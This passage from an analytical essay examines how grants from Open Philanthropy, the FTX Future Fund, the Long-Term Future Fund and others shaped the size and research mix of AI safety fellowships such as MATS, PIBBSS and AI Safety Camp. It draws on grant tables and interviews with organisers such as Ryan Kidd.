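| November 2022 | MATS | Open Philanthropy | $3.59 million | Third cohort |
| June 2023 | MATS | Open Philanthropy | $1.67 million | Fourth cohort |
| November 2023 | MATS | Open Philanthropy | $733,000 | Winter 2023-24 cohort |
| May and June 2024 | MATS | Open Philanthropy | $5.76 million | Summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 cohorts |
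| 2025 | MATS | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | $20.0 million | Not given |
| Late 2021 | PIBBSS | Long-Term Future Fund | $305,000 | Interdisciplinary summer fellowship |
| June 2022 | PIBBSS | Long-Term Future Fund | $180,000 | More fellows than planned, and a local residency |
| March 2023 | PIBBSS | Open Philanthropy | $239,000 | Summer fellowship for academics |
| April 2025 | PIBBSS | Open Philanthropy | $1.69 million | Summer fellowship for academics |
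| By July 2022 | AI Safety Camp | FTX Future Fund | $290,000 | Not given |
| By July 2022 | AI Safety Camp | EA Funds | $180,000 | Not given |
| By July 2022 | AI Safety Camp | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $130,000 | Not given |

The table omits several smaller MATS grants. They include $245,000 to the AI company Conjecture for its work with the program (Open Philanthropy, *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*) and $660,000 for the winter 2024-25 cohort's research expenses (Good Ventures, *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*). Longterm Wiki lists another $710,000, which let up to ten mentors and fellows continue their research.

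The stated purposes of Open Philanthropy's grants are weak evidence of which research it wanted. Its entries for MATS from November 2023 to December 2024 all include the phrase "AI alignment, interpretability, and governance". But MATS had no governance mentors in the first cohort covered by those entries, and it halved interpretability's share over the next year. Open Philanthropy also classed some of the money as capacity building, including the grants in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. A funder that mainly wants more capable people in the field has less reason to choose their research subjects.

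### What the collapse of FTX removed

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 and ended when FTX collapsed that November. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund had made 262 grants and investments by the middle of the year, worth about $132 million, including about $20 million for AI. Its AI funding in those four months exceeded the $13 million that the Long-Term Future Fund recommended for all causes between January 2022 and April 2023.

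The Future Fund also chose projects in an unusual way, by giving more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. It usually approved their choices within three days, and by June they had given out about $31 million. The fund's staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of these grants, by value, on their own judgement. Because an organiser with a strange idea had to persuade only one regrantor, the other $6 million or so went to projects that might not have got past a central committee.

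The fund gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, at Cornell's mathematics department, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. It also granted up to $490,000 to run a nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for as many as 100 students.

MATS never took money from FTX, Ryan Kidd told the podcast host Jacob Haimes in an interview released in February 2026. But FTX's collapse affected other funders. Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available, and that 28% of its earlier grants that year would not have met the new standards. By July 2023 it had about one month's spending in reserve and had put many promising grants on hold. This mattered to MATS fellows because the fund was one of the two usual sources of money for the extension after the main program.

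The Long-Term Future Fund wasn't a fully independent alternative to Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45% of its money in 2022. With the Future Fund gone, a program that Open Philanthropy didn't want to support had few other sources of funding.

Open Philanthropy's support for MATS fell for a time. It awarded $3.59 million in grants for the third cohort in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. It awarded less than half as much for the fourth, though the two cohorts were about the same size. Other donors may have made up some of the difference, but MATS was short of money the following summer.

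### Paying for a list of mentors

A funder can change a program's research mix without asking for any particular subject. It can give more to programs whose mentors it likes, fund only a limited number of places, or let some programs close while others grow.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave the clearest statement of the first kind of influence. Evan Hubinger evaluated the original PIBBSS application and was MATS's first mentor at about the same time. He wrote that the fund decided "primarily based on the strong selection of mentors". He worried that fellows from other disciplines might not stay in AI safety, but thought the grant was worth making, partly to find out whether they would. The fund's interest in mentors helped an interdisciplinary program get started.

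By contrast, the fund supported MATS in 2022 because junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment research and the program had many more qualified applicants than places. The write-up names all seven mentors, including Mark Xu, whom the original call did not list, but gives no argument for their research areas.

Most of the evidence about Open Philanthropy comes from Kidd, whose program, MATS, depends on its money. In 2023 Kidd wrote that MATS's choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". Kidd largely agreed with those preferences but was looking for other large donors so that MATS could support more speculative research, which suggests the existing funders were less keen on such work. Rocket and colleagues also said that a cohort's funding depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for its mentors, so MATS might have had fewer places if it had chosen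 mentors its funders disliked.

Kidd gave a fuller account in the interview with Haimes. In the early years, Open Philanthropy's staff discussed with MATS which kinds of research they wanted to support. Kidd tried to work out how the funder made its decisions and build a better version of that process. MATS formed a committee of experts whom Open Philanthropy consulted or would have consulted, and chose mentors based on their advice. Open Philanthropy liked the system and increased its funding for MATS.

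Haimes saw this as a possible warning sign because it sounded as if MATS picked mentors to get funded. Kidd rejected that description. He said that for at least two and a half years, the funder had trusted MATS's process and MATS had not consulted the funder about mentors. Kidd compared MATS to a regrantor, with Coefficient Giving supplying the budget and MATS deciding how to use it.

Both could be right. If MATS asks the experts its main funder trusts, it will tend to choose mentors the funder likes, even if nobody at the funder sees the list. This is still weaker control than a grant officer rejecting mentors, because the experts can disagree with the funder and with each other. Relying on these experts also makes the funder's influence hard to measure. When MATS and Open Philanthropy favour the same research, one may be following the other, or both may be following the same advisors.

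The advisory panel began only with the winter 2024-25 cohort, so it can't explain why so many theory mentors were missing in summer 2023. Open Philanthropy's earlier discussions with MATS might have contributed, but MATS turned away very few people that summer, so any influence would mostly have been on whom it approached.

### Money and the number of places

According to Kidd in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, MATS could have supported another 10 to 15 fellows in November 2023, with seven more mentors, at $21,000 per fellow. A donor could have made the winter cohort of 63 about 16% to 24% larger for $210,000 to $315,000.

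More funding probably wouldn't have brought back much theory. Kidd listed the extra mentors' employers as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Center for AI Safety. Most of these were better known for experiments than for agent foundations. The shortage of money that winter may even have kept the empirical share slightly lower.

Extra money would have changed the field's mix more at PIBBSS. In its funding appeal, PIBBSS planned for 10 fellows if it raised $1.2 million, and for 20 if it raised $3 million to cover 18 months. It estimated that each additional fellow would cost about $30,000 for three months. Ten more places at PIBBSS could have gone to biologists, lawyers or philosophers who would have struggled to get into an empirical stream at MATS.

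Donated computing could also slightly affect the research mix. MATS lists $35,000 in credits from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 worth of access to OpenAI's tools in March 2026. Credits for running language models are most useful to people who experiment on them, although theorists now use such tools too. These amounts are tiny compared with the cash funding.

### Which programs survive

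AI Safety Camp lost its largest funder when FTX collapsed. In early 2023 it asked Open Philanthropy for a grant to cover the money it had received from FTX, and Open Philanthropy declined. The organisers didn't apply for regular support because they thought none of Open Philanthropy's grant programs suited the camp. As they understood it, these funded individuals early in their careers, university courses, and programs that selected highly talented young people.

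The camp nearly closed in 2024. It needed $58,000 to run a budget version of its next edition. In May and June of that year, Open Philanthropy awarded MATS about 100 times that amount. If the camp had closed, the field would have lost a program that hosted both mathematical projects by unknown researchers and campaigns to stop AI, neither of which MATS would readily have taken on.

The organisers' explanation concerns the kind of people the camp admitted, not the subjects they worked on. At the Long-Term Future Fund, Oliver Habryka rejected the camp because of the quality of its projects and their leads. Neither reason is a preference for experiments over theory, but both favour programs with selective admissions and established mentors. Because many established mentors ran experiments, funding such programs could move the field towards empirical work even if no funder intended it.

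### Did funding cause the shift towards experiments?

A shortage of money can't explain the large changes at MATS in 2024, because MATS said that year that funding wasn't its current bottleneck. Interpretability's share kept falling because of how MATS chose its mentors, and the advisors' scores would have mattered however much money it had.

The later increase in funding also suggests that something other than money was limiting agent foundations work at MATS, probably the supply of mentors or how highly MATS and its advisors rated the work. Open Philanthropy's support for MATS nearly tripled, from $7.1 million in grants in 2024 to $20.0 million in donations in 2025, counting Good Ventures. MATS's summer 2025 cohort was 27% larger than the previous one, but the number of fellows working on agent foundations had probably not grown since winter 2023-24.

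Open Philanthropy also funded other disciplines. Its 2025 grants to PIBBSS totalled seven times its 2023 grant, and Good Ventures describes the purpose in almost the same words for both years, as research by academics on parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. In both years, PIBBSS received about 8% of the money Open Philanthropy gave to MATS and PIBBSS. The 2023 figure may be too high, because Open Philanthropy often split its support for a MATS cohort between two organisations, and only one grant for winter 2023-24 is counted here. If a second grant is missing, PIBBSS's share rose between 2023 and 2025.

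By 2025, MATS was receiving nearly $12 for every $1 that went to PIBBSS, and most of MATS's research was empirical. Open Philanthropy could therefore have increased funding for both programs at the same rate, with no change in its preferences, and still have added far more experimenters to the field than biologists or lawyers.

### Why Kidd gave money to PIBBSS

The best evidence that funders' preferences did change is Kidd's explanation of a grant to PIBBSS. In 2024 Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund, which has its own regrantors. In a comment on PIBBSS's appeal, Kidd wrote that the large AI safety funders had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability, towards applied research and towards basic research that was useful for governance, such as evaluations.

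Kidd thought PIBBSS mainly supported basic research that was unlikely to succeed but could be vital if alignment proved unusually hard. For example, the first advanced AI systems might be unable to help researchers align later ones, or AI might improve too suddenly for step-by-step methods to keep up. Kidd thought MATS had the better overall mix, with about half its technical research basic and half applied, but that it made sense for PIBBSS to specialise in neglected ideas given what MATS and the AI companies already supported.

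The grant was the minimum the appeal needed, and Kidd made it to give other donors time to consider the project. Kidd acknowledged that it wouldn't make a large difference to an organisation with PIBBSS's budget. Kidd also admitted to not knowing how to evaluate this kind of research, and would rather have left that to experts. Funders who want to support unusual ideas often have this problem, because few people are qualified to judge the ideas, and those people may be the ones asking for money.

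The trend Kidd described fits MATS's move in 2024 from interpretability towards oversight and control, which Kidd classed as applied. But MATS had its own reasons for that change, and Kidd was describing funders in general, without naming grants they had refused. In the same comment, Kidd suggested that PIBBSS might find it easier to raise money if it moved towards mainstream interpretability. If so, interpretability was losing favour with funders but was still easier to fund than the speculative work PIBBSS had been doing.

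Nora Ammann, who had led PIBBSS until that June, gave another explanation for its change of direction. Ammann hadn't been entirely happy with the research from the first two years. Some theories had seemed promising but led nowhere because nobody had found a way to test them. So Ammann wanted 10% to 15% of a cohort to do empirical machine-learning work, and would start to worry if the share went above 20%. Although an organiser might not want to admit that funding drove the change, this explanation is specific and matches PIBBSS's own complaints about its early cohorts.

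Funders may also have been moving towards work that AI companies would have done anyway. PIBBSS told donors that it expected companies to put a lot of effort into making models harder to trick and training them to behave well. If so, donations would do more good in areas that companies don't fund. The case for applied research is that it may produce results sooner, which matters more to a funder who expects powerful AI soon. Kidd told Haimes that Open Philanthropy had been more sceptical before it "woke up" to how near such systems were. That may explain both the larger grants and the preference for practical work.

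### Would other funders have chosen differently?

MATS has not found the range of funders Kidd wanted in 2023. In 2024, Open Philanthropy provided 65% of the cash donations MATS lists. Another 24% came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, MATS's former fiscal sponsor, which may have been passing on earlier grants. In 2025, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures together provided 96%.

But having more funders might not have given MATS more freedom. Kidd told Haimes that other funders had been choosier than Coefficient Giving about the research they wanted MATS to support. His main example was Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and he thought the Navigation Fund might be another. These funders try to fill gaps that Coefficient Giving has left, so they have more reason to care about the subject of the research. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a donor with a clear subject focus,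 gave MATS $68,294 in January 2025. That was about 0.3% of the year's cash donations, too little to change the mix much.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which had helped start both MATS and PIBBSS, announced in 2026 that it was closing. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers had other work they considered more valuable and that many other grantmakers had entered the field. The post's author also found that full-time grantmakers rarely know any area deeply enough to back overlooked or "low status" ideas with conviction. Unusual grants, including some for work close to policy or advocacy, had required so much legal work that the author had begun to avoid considering them.

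Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, launched in August 2026 with about $0.9 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money. EA Funds' announcement lists technical AI safety and governance as the main priorities and also mentions field-building and forecasting. Technical safety could include theory, but the announcement doesn't single out theory or other disciplines.

Most of the rest, up to about $2.8 million, was to go to existing applicants and through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka started. The platform's first round was expected to give out $15 million to $25 million. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. One of the funders is Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Good Ventures, so the money isn't entirely new. But a project that most evaluators dislike can still get money if one funder trusts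 an evaluator who likes it, which gives organisers of unusual programs some of what they lost with the Future Fund.
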